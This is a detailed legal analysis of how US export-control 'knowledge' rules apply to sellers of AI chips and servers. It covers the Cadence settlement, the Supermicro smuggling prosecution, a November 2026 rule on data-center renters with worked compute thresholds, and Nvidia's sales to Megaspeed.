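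BIS alleged that the sales and technical staff had reason to know that CSCC was the university, but said only that the finance and management staff had information that "should have prompted further due diligence". The credit manager noticed that CSCC had no public existence, which is a red flag, but the finance department was assessing whether CSCC would pay its bills and apparently didn't pass the information on to anyone responsible for exports.

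It is unclear whether BIS thinks it can combine what several employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. Its summary refers to information that should have been apparent to people "in multiple roles over a period of several years", which sounds like a collective test. But BIS didn't need one, because individual salespeople and technicians had each seen enough to connect the customer with the university.

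### Did BIS apply an objective test to Cadence?

Parts of the Cadence order support the objective reading of knowledge. BIS begins by accusing the company of acting with reason to know, or with "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". The second phrase does not appear in section 772.1. Under it, a seller would be liable for failing to investigate a suspicious customer, even without concluding that anything was probably wrong. In the individual charges, BIS instead uses "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability". The word "including" implies that reason to know is broader than awareness of a high probability.

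A server maker facing similar charges would have a good argument against BIS's broader paraphrase of "knowledge." BIS quoted the actual definition in the same order, and an agency can't broaden a regulation by paraphrasing it in a settlement. The facts also didn't require a broader test, because an employee who warns colleagues to be careful with a customer's name is aware of the problem. Cadence agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case and, according to the Department of Justice, admitted "having knowledge" that CSCC was an alias. The civil and criminal resolutions together cost Cadence more than $140 million, with half of BIS's penalty credited once Cadence had paid the criminal penalty.

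BIS wrote in the order that awareness "may be inferred" from conscious disregard or willful avoidance, whereas section 772.1 uses "is inferred". The difference helps sellers, because BIS evidently does not think the regulation requires a judge to find knowledge whenever there is evidence of avoidance.

The order gives less support to two common defenses, that the company's lawyers did not know and that the seller asked the customer for an assurance. Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection only in September 2020, when a rule change led them to introduce stricter checks, and they then stopped sales to CSCC. Their earlier ignorance did not help the company, because its Chinese employees already knew. Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* notes that Cadence had one export control officer during the relevant period, while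 some employees earned commissions for meeting sales quotas. In January 2019 Cadence had also asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user was involved. BIS mentioned the request as an example of due diligence but also charged sales made after that date, and even a signed assurance offers little protection if the seller's own technicians have been to the customer's campus.

After cutting off CSCC, Cadence made a second mistake by agreeing to transfer the customer's contracts and products to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but Cadence had reason to know that the products had reached CSCC illegally, so transferring them breached General Prohibition Ten. By then, staff at headquarters had the relevant knowledge. A deputy general counsel wrote that "we also know they are related", and another employee called CSCC and Phytium "the same customer".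 Cadence transferred software and chip designs but stopped before moving any hardware.

The last three charges against Cadence concerned software that Huawei, SMIC and Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, downloaded after BIS had put them on the Entity List. Gaps in Cadence's systems allowed the downloads. BIS charged these exports under section 764.2(a) and did not allege that Cadence knew about them. General Prohibition Five, which enforces the Entity List requirement, contains the disputed word "knowingly", but BIS apparently doesn't accept that the word gives sellers a defense. Seagate and Applied Materials could hardly have used that defense, since they knew their customers' names. Cadence might have, but it settled, so no judge considered the argument.

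### The prosecutions over AI chips

In criminal cases about AI hardware, prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted willfully, meaning that he knew his conduct was unlawful. They have relied on evidence that the defendants tried to hide what they were doing.

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network they accused of smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, faced conspiracy charges for allegedly helping to disguise the goods or their destination. The guilty pleas settle the question of knowledge for Hsu and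 his company, but the claims about Yuan and Gong were still unproven at the time of the announcement.

In a much bigger case, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other people in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Supermicro is one of the largest makers of AI servers, and Liaw was a board member and senior vice president. The others, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and alleged intermediary.

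Prosecutors allege that the three diverted at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* reports that, according to prosecutors, the official buyer was a front company in Southeast Asia, and Liaw and Chang directed its executives. Fortune (2026) adds that prosecutors allege Liaw masterminded the scheme and the participants deceived auditors about where the servers were.

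If prosecutors can prove this, they will have little trouble proving the required mental state, because a person who stages false evidence for an auditor knows what the auditor is looking for and probably knows that the truth would stop the sales. Connecting each defendant to the deception may be harder. An executive could have pushed for sales to a customer without knowing that others were misleading the auditors, and a jury would then have to decide what he understood about the customer.

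Liaw and Sun have pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's plea on April 1, and Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty* reported Sun's plea and a trial date of November 2, 2026. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond and had resigned from his positions at the company. Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

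Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). That doesn't rule out a civil case. BIS attributed a shipping manager's knowledge to Amplifier Research, and it would have a stronger argument for attributing the knowledge of a director and senior vice president to Supermicro. Supermicro could reply that the alleged scheme was meant to deceive the company too, but it would have to explain why it should not answer for a senior officer whose alleged conduct brought in billions of dollars of sales. If BIS charged the company over all $2.5 billion worth of servers, the maximum civil penalty would be $5 billion. BIS would also consider Supermicro's record, which includes an earlier export-control violation involving Iran, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion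 in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026).

### Has an AI hardware maker paid a penalty for failing to ask?

There is no well-known case of BIS penalizing a maker of AI chips or servers solely for failing to investigate a customer. The company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling, not to failing to investigate its customers. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors accuse individuals of arranging the diversion themselves.

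Cadence is the closest case. BIS criticized its finance staff for continuing to do business with a customer they couldn't verify. But their failure to investigate was supporting evidence, and the charges rested mainly on evidence that salespeople and technicians had seen the name of a Chinese military university. With only the finance department's evidence, BIS would have had to argue that a missing internet presence and poor credit made it highly probable that the customer was that university.

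One would expect this, because the EAR contain no separate offense of failing to investigate a red flag. A seller that asks nothing also tends to leave little evidence of what it suspected. BIS can handle ordinary carelessness with warning letters, which may never become public. By contrast, Export Compliance Daily reported in 2022 that BIS had begun to publish all its charging letters. The public record may therefore make BIS look more tolerant of careless sellers than it is.

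It may also be too early to tell. The Cadence and Applied Materials settlements came about three and a half years after the last violations in each case. At that pace, BIS would only now be finishing cases about AI servers that companies sold in the first half of 2023, well before it issued most of its chip-specific red flags and before the diversion alleged at Supermicro. A seller that ignored red flag 21 in early 2025 might not face a charging letter until 2028.

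## November 2026: licenses that depend on knowing who uses a data center

Before November 2026, a Shanghai company's Japanese subsidiary needed a US license to buy Nvidia's best chips, but the company could rent the same chips from an independent data center in Japan. BIS had advised since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. BIS's interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap with a new end-use control, section 744.24. Under this control, a chip seller may need a license because of what its customer's customers do.

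BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that rented chips can train the same AI models as purchased ones, and that such models could help China's military and intelligence services with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 export statute to issue the 132-page rule without first giving notice and taking public comments. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

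### What triggers the license requirement

A company needs a license under section 744.24 if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that advanced chips or servers will go into a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of arms-embargoed countries, including China. The data center itself can be anywhere, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

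BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The control applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s.

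With eight H100s per server, it takes 95 servers to exceed the threshold, so the order for 96 was just large enough to count. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 334 of them are needed. Either way, the hardware would fit in a data center with about one megawatt of power, which is small for the AI industry.

According to Morrison Foerster, whether a license is necessary depends on how much computing power the Chinese-headquartered companies can use, so the size of a single sale is not enough to determine this. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Shanghai company and stay below the threshold. But if a server maker delivers 400 H100s to a data center that already has 400 from a competitor, and a Shanghai company has reserved all 800, the total is about 12.6 million. That crosses the threshold, although neither delivery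 would have done so alone. The server maker can't calculate the total without knowing what the data center already owns.

The seller may also have to consider more than one site, because BIS adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Two sites in Osaka and Fukuoka with 500 H100s each have a TPP of 7.9 million each, or 15.8 million together if the operator has linked them. A seller that checks only the delivery addresses would miss the link. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

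The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to it refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in one data center, each has 7.9 million and neither crosses the threshold, but together they do. The threshold is for "aggregate" performance, which suggests combining the companies' totals, although the word could mean only adding up each company's chips. A seller would be unwise to rely on that narrower reading, because it would let a data center supply any number of Chinese companies with 759 H100s each. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

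The control also covers indirect access. If a Japanese data center rents its chips to a cloud company in Dubai, which then rents them to a firm in Shenzhen, the control applies to the Shenzhen firm's use.

Foreign server makers also lose a defense. The EAR normally exclude foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on this exclusion when there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". If BIS applies those words literally, a Taiwanese server maker's goods could fall under the EAR, and it might need a license, because of something only its distributor knew. That would be a large change, since an independent company's knowledge doesn't ordinarily count as the seller's. The server maker could still argue that section 744.24 requires a license only if the company making the transfer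 itself knows of the prohibited use.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or videos to social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. A seller may therefore have to know what the Chinese tenant is doing as well as who it is. A retailer that rents 1,000 H100s to recommend shoes could use the same chips, under the same lease, to train a language model. A seller relying on the exemption would want some evidence of the tenant's plans, such as a contract that limits what the tenant can run.

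### Is "robust due diligence" a legal requirement?

In the summary at the front of the rule, BIS writes that chip exporters, like foreign foundries and data centers, "are required to perform robust due diligence" on customers "as part of complying with this new control". This includes checking whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If this is a legal duty, a server maker could violate it by failing to investigate, even if its machines went to a Japanese hospital. If BIS is only describing prudent conduct, the failure matters only as evidence of what the server maker knew.

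The summary is not part of the Code of Federal Regulations, so a binding duty would have to come from the operative text. The license requirement in that text depends on knowledge. In the rule's background section, BIS introduces section 744.24(a)(1) with "knowledge" in quotation marks, as the EAR do with defined terms, and does not mention a separate duty to investigate. Morrison Foerster and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describe the same trigger.

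The sentence also covers three kinds of company in different positions. Foundries do have to establish facts about a chip's designer, or BIS presumes the chip is restricted. Data-center operators know whom they bill, though they may have to find out who owns those customers. For exporters, the only obvious requirement comes from the knowledge test.

The sentence also doesn't match the control closely. An exporter's customer is usually a distributor or a data-center operator, but the license depends on who rents the computing power. An exporter could investigate its customers thoroughly, as BIS says it must, and learn nothing about the tenants. The sentence is also broader than the control on ownership. A Chinese investor with 10 percent of a Japanese tenant has some direct ownership, but a license is necessary only if the tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed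 place.

BIS has been more direct elsewhere. Red flag 29, currently suspended, gives sellers an "affirmative duty" to determine how much of a customer is owned by listed companies. BIS's January 2026 policy for selling H200-class chips to China makes know-your-customer checks a condition for case-by-case review. The buyer must use "rigorous" procedures to stop unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely. A seller that describes those procedures in its application has made a statement to BIS, so the stricter "reasonably prudent person" test applies to its duty to correct that statement.

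The definition in section 772.1 should govern section 744.24, whoever wrote it, because the new section uses a term that the EAR already define. A prosecutor might still suggest that the drafters intended a broader test. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and Treasury treats "reason to know" as a separate kind of knowledge in its own investment rules.

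The sentence is best read as BIS's view of what compliance takes in practice. Failing to investigate would be a violation in itself only if the codified regulations separately required an investigation.

Sellers would still take a risk by ignoring it. Before November, a seller could cite the no-duty rule in the "Know Your Customer" guidance to explain why it never asked who would rent its machines. BIS can now answer that it told the whole industry to investigate. This would not prove that the seller was aware of a high probability of Chinese use, but it would make the decision not to ask look more deliberate. It would also matter for the penalty if BIS proved a violation, because under its settlement guidelines BIS considers what reasonable due diligence would have uncovered.

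BIS's existing red flags help only partly. Red flag 21 applies when the "ultimate owner or user of the items" is uncertain. If the user is the data-center operator, the seller can resolve the flag by identifying the operator, without asking who rents the servers. If renters are users too, almost every sale to an independent cloud company raises the flag, because the company's customers change constantly. BIS wrote the flag with physical equipment in mind, and its example of a distributor with no factory doesn't clarify whether renters count as users.

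### What a seller can find out about the renters

Suppose a server maker in California sells 200 servers, containing a total of 1,600 H100s, to an independent data-center operator in Japan. The order has a TPP of about 25.3 million. The order alone could trigger the control only if Chinese-headquartered companies had access to at least 760 of the chips, or almost half.

That simplifies the server maker's task. It can ask the operator which customers have reserved large shares of the capacity, where their ultimate parent companies are based, and whether they may rent the chips to others. It doesn't need the name of every startup that will rent a single machine for a week. An operator that is borrowing money to build the site will often have signed its main tenants already, because lenders want to know where the income will come from. The operator can also attest to the total share of capacity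 it expects to rent to Chinese companies and describe how it checks new customers.

Some facts about who uses a data center are still hard for a seller to learn. The operator may have promised its tenants confidentiality, or may not have found tenants yet. A cloud company that rents half the building may have hundreds of customers, and it may be unclear who owns them. A chipmaker that sells to the server maker is another step removed from the users, unless it deals with the data center directly.

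The table shows how the knowledge test might apply to the Japanese order, assuming that the exemption for recommender systems is not available:

| What the server maker knows when it ships | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai company has reserved 1,000 of the H100s | Yes, because its share has a TPP of 15.8 million |
| A Shanghai company has reserved 500, and the operator has no other Chinese customers or linked sites | No, because its share has a TPP of 7.9 million |
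| The operator will not name a tenant that has reserved 1,000 | Not automatically, but the refusal is a red flag, and shipping anyway invites an inference of knowledge |
| The operator has no tenants yet but is advertising mainly to AI companies in Shenzhen | Probably, if the server maker thinks the advertising is very likely to succeed |
| An American company has signed a five-year lease for the whole site | No, even if the American company leaves after a year |

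The fourth case shows why it matters that BIS's definition of knowledge covers future events. No Chinese company has access on the day of the sale, and perhaps none ever will. The server maker's estimate of someone else's future sales may be little better than a guess.

Sellers have to make these judgments with less help than they might want. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes BIS as emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. This is a particular problem when a rule's threshold is untested. A large server maker can hire lawyers to decide whether two data centers are linked, but a small reseller is more likely to turn down the order or accept it without settling the question.

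The government can reasonably reply to this complaint that someone in the chain nearly always knows who the largest tenants are, because someone invoices them. A seller can make disclosure a condition of the sale, and operators that want scarce chips have a strong reason to agree. This argument is much weaker for small or indirect users, about whom the operator may know no more than the seller.

### If the data center changes its customers later

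The words "at the time of the transaction" protect a seller whose information was good when it shipped the hardware. If the American tenant in Japan leaves after a year and the operator rents 1,000 of the H100s to a company in Shanghai, the server maker's sale remains lawful. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs its own license. The data center's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, must obtain that license, even if that party had no role in the original purchase.

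But the server maker probably still does business with the data center. It may have a maintenance contract, a stock of spare parts and an order for the next phase of construction. If its engineers learn that a Shanghai company has taken over most of the site and that the operator has no license, General Prohibition Ten forbids the server maker to keep servicing the machines involved. It would also need a good reason to believe that the chips in the next order were for somebody else, because it now knows what the operator did with the last one.

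A seller might therefore prefer a contract that doesn't require the operator to report new tenants. This doesn't hurt the seller on the original sale, because later information can't change what it knew when it shipped. For repairs and repeat orders, the arrangement looks more like self-blinding, especially if the seller's standard contract used to require such reports. A clause requiring the operator to report large changes in its customers, and to obtain any required license before making them, gives the seller some protection, but the seller then has to read the reports.

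Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS gives the 90 days to these data centers, although Johnson reports that they are for companies with pending chip sales. Sellers have a much narrower concession, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments already on their way.

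The threat of "future export restrictions" is odd, because BIS would normally warn of a penalty for operating without a required license. One possible explanation is that BIS doubts it could fine an operator under section 744.24 if the operator has only continued an old service and has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. BIS can still cut off the operator's supply of new chips, so in practice it relies on sellers to enforce the rule. A server maker that receives an order from such a data center in March 2027 should ask to see the license, because it would have trouble justifying a failure to ask.

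The deadline is also in tension with BIS's earlier advice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS told bona fide data-center operators in May 2026 that they did not have to stop using or servicing advanced chips if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. An operator that kept a Chinese tenant because of this guidance had about nine months before it needed a license to continue.

Morrison Foerster's more serious objection is that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. An operator accused of breaking the law in 2025 could cite BIS's long-standing position on cloud computing. Hardware sellers face an indirect risk, because a company that now repairs chips could be charged under General Prohibition Ten if BIS maintains that the chips reached a data center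 unlawfully before November 2026. The company could answer that it couldn't have had knowledge of a violation when BIS's own advice suggested there wasn't one.

### Five countries where the seller's knowledge doesn't matter

BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

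A server maker that wants to send 20 machines to a Thai university needs a license even if it has met the researchers and inspected the building. The 12-million threshold doesn't change this, because it is part of section 744.24. If the server maker ships without a license, its confidence in the university is not a defense to a civil charge, though it might reduce the penalty.

Wallace Timmeny's view of the anti-bribery law was that the country alone could be a red flag. BIS takes a similar approach to the five countries, but it does not leave the investigation to the seller. The seller submits what it knows about the customer, and the government decides. This is slower for honest exporters, but unlike the knowledge test, it gives them an answer before they ship.

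The requirement exempts companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, provided that the seller meets certain reporting requirements. A seller that is honestly unaware of a renter's Chinese parent doesn't need a license under section 744.24, but a seller that wrongly believes a buyer has an American parent does need one, because the exemption doesn't apply. If a seller ships to a company in Kuala Lumpur that has forged papers showing a parent in Delaware, the seller has made an unlicensed export to Malaysia, even if the forgery was convincing. The exemption therefore gives sellers a stronger reason to trace ownership than the "robust due diligence" sentence does.

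Renters matter even when the data center operator has an American parent. If a US company runs a data center in Malaysia and rents 1,000 H100s there to a Shanghai firm, the exemption covers the shipment to Malaysia, but section 744.24 still applies because it covers data centers everywhere.

The seller's knowledge also matters again when goods travel through a third country. If a distributor in Japan buys servers and sends them to Malaysia without a license, the original server maker's liability depends mainly on whether it knew of the plan, as with a resale to Shenzhen. BIS has made direct sales to Malaysia harder, which gives smugglers more reason to use distributors in countries such as Japan, so sellers will have to examine those distributors' orders more carefully. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status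 under US export controls.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule still applies only when hardware moves or its use abroad changes. If the operator of a data center in Texas buys chips from an American company and rents them to a firm in Shanghai, it has not exported the chips, so section 744.24 does not apply to it.

Congress has considered giving BIS power over the remote access itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' internet or cloud access to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then require a license for renting out the Texas chips. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, and the Senate version is S. 3519. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think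 tank, wrote that the new bill had bipartisan support but faced resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which were wary of such a broad power over an international service. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

It would mainly affect cloud companies and data-center operators. Wise (2026), in *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access*, expects them to need more due diligence, customer verification and records of individual transactions. It would affect hardware sellers indirectly. Operators would have to collect more information about their renters for their own licenses, so a server maker that asked for it would be more likely to get an answer. An operator that claimed not to know who its largest customers were would also look much more suspicious.

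## December 2026: what Nvidia would have had to know about Megaspeed

Nvidia's disputed sales to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, took place before the data-center rule existed, so the older knowledge test governs them. US officials suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia hardware to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting or would divert them to China. But under the EAR, a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion has knowledge of it, even if the seller doesn't believe the customer is diverting or will divert the chips.

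### What is established and what is alleged

The firmest facts come from a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity and began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

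Megaspeed has reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Much of it came through Nvidia's hardware partners, which build the chips into servers.

No court or agency has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted any of this. The company calls the reports about it "not supported by verifiable evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable count would be valuable evidence because it would show how many chips are still in Megaspeed's racks and therefore not in China.

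BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. A significant risk can be well below a high probability, so the listing doesn't show that BIS thought diversion highly probable, let alone that Nvidia did.

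The most concrete allegation concerns a rack of Nvidia Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found that the rack came from the server maker Gigabyte, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). The firm that pledged the rack as collateral says it has only ordinary business ties to Megaspeed. Gigabyte says it sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, and nobody has confirmed how it got to China, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). A license for Malaysia would not have covered the move to Shanghai. But the rack holds only 72 GPUs, and it may never have belonged to Megaspeed.

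The Justice Department leads the criminal investigation, which the joint statement describes as an investigation of Megaspeed, not Nvidia. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no charges as of December 1. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offense by mid-November, but their investigation continues. Nvidia's board has opened its own inquiry, and committees in both houses of Congress are investigating. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17.

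### The warning signs by date

A warning sign counts as evidence of knowledge only for sales that Nvidia made after learning of it. Several of the signs below come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Megaspeed's founding date and the financing claims come from *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary hostile to Nvidia.

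| Date | Warning sign | When Nvidia could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed, a new company, starts acquiring Nvidia hardware | When it first dealt with Megaspeed |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Apparently not before May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | On receiving the request |
| Late summer 2025 | Singapore detains Alice Huang | By the time Nvidia's general counsel called a senior Commerce official about it |
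| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia, five months after Nvidia's ban | Unclear |
| By December 2025 | Bloomberg asks Nvidia about missing hardware | When Bloomberg asked |
| May 2026 | Culper Research, which bets against companies' shares, alleges that Megaspeed has deep ties to China and financing from Alibaba | On publication, if not before |
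| November 2026 | News reports describe the Shanghai rack, and BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | On publication, if not before |

For sales in 2023 and 2024, Nvidia could clearly see only the first of these, Megaspeed's limited business background. That has been a red flag since the 1980s, and it is more striking when the buyer spends billions of dollars. Nvidia could reply that the AI boom produced many new cloud companies with large orders. That might explain why Megaspeed was so new, but not who was paying for the hardware or who would use it.

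Nvidia might have found other signs by searching. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed with past Chinese state investment. Those records might have been available at the time of Nvidia's sales, though the article came much later. In the *Epsilon* sanctions case, a public website was enough to give a seller "reason to know". On the better reading of the EAR, however, BIS would have to show that somebody at Nvidia was aware of the connection or had avoided learning about it.

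After receiving the records request in May 2025, Nvidia could hardly say that nothing about Megaspeed was suspicious, even though the request was not an accusation. Any sales between the request and the June ban would be harder to defend than earlier ones.

The November 2025 imports, worth about $787 million, may not mean that Nvidia knew of a violation. Breaking Nvidia's own ban does not in itself violate the EAR, and BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until a year later. A server maker could have supplied the chips from stock it bought before the ban, or sold them to an intermediary. Nvidia would have knowledge of a violation only if, when it sold the chips to its partner, it was aware of a high probability that they would go somewhere unlawful. Knowing that they would go to Megaspeed would be an important part of the evidence for that, but would not be enough by itself.

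### Nvidia's checks and what the government told it

Nvidia stresses that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily. A spokesperson quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an is-informed letter at the time. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inspections had accounted for all of Megaspeed's hardware. Nvidia added that it had asked US officials whether it had to stop supplying the company, and they said no. According to Nvidia, Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components.

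A seller that asks the government about a customer and gets a reassuring answer has good evidence that its belief was honest. The strength of that evidence depends on what Nvidia asked, whom it asked and what it disclosed. An official who said "no" may have meant only that no listing or letter required a cutoff, not that Megaspeed was trustworthy. Investigators might also have wanted to avoid alerting Megaspeed by stopping its supplies.

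Bloomberg's reporting casts doubt on Nvidia's checks. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia's count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, which it gave to US officials, was 50,000 too low, a gap equal to more than a third of all the GPUs Megaspeed reportedly acquired. Nvidia also told Washington it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy, Stanciuc reports. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

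The low count could help or hurt Nvidia. If Nvidia had lost track of what its partners were selling, it may not have known that those 50,000 chips were going to Megaspeed, and it could not easily have known what Megaspeed would do with them. If somebody at Nvidia knew the right figure and left chips out, that would suggest the company had something to hide, and misleading officials could be a separate violation.

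Nvidia's reason for the ban is also unclear. The ban came a month after the records request, but in about August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel Tim Teter told a White House official that the company had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. A cautious company may drop a customer as soon as investigators ask about it, even if the company doesn't think diversion is likely. An internal message from June 2025 saying that the chips were probably going to China would be stronger evidence that Nvidia thought diversion likely, especially if the sender had thought so for months.

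Members of Congress are now asking what the government told Nvidia. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its security concerns with the company. If officials did not share their suspicions, those suspicions are not evidence of what Nvidia knew. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has told Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every is-informed letter since January 1, 2025. The list would show whether BIS had imposed a license requirement on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed by letter since that date. It would not necessarily include red-flag letters, which would be better evidence of what Nvidia knew, or any letters from 2023 and 2024.

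### What Huang's statement leaves open

Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang told House investigators in a prepared statement that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In his Senate testimony he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." In *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, Hanson (2026) observes that proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate wording. That wording is also closer to the legal question, which concerns the seller's state of mind at the time of the sale, though it is still not the EAR test.

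In ordinary speech, a manager who thinks there is an 85% chance of diversion might say that he believes it is happening. He might also say, quite sincerely, that he doesn't believe it yet because nobody has confirmed it. Under the EAR his choice of verb makes no difference, because he is aware of a high probability. The following hypothetical findings show how the two tests can diverge:

| What investigators might find | Could Nvidia say it did not "believe" in the diversion? | Knowledge under the EAR? |
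|---|---|---|
| A compliance analyst judged diversion very likely but unconfirmed, and sales continued | Yes, if belief means being convinced | Yes |
| Managers saw strong evidence of diversion but talked themselves into trusting Megaspeed | Yes | Probably, because the EAR have no exception for actual belief |
| A regional salesperson expected diversion and told nobody | Senior executives could say so sincerely | Probably, if the salesperson's awareness counts as the company's |
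| Staff avoided asking for installation sites because they expected a bad answer | Yes | Probably, because their avoidance is evidence of awareness |
| Staff missed signs that a careful seller would have noticed | Yes | No, on the subjective reading |

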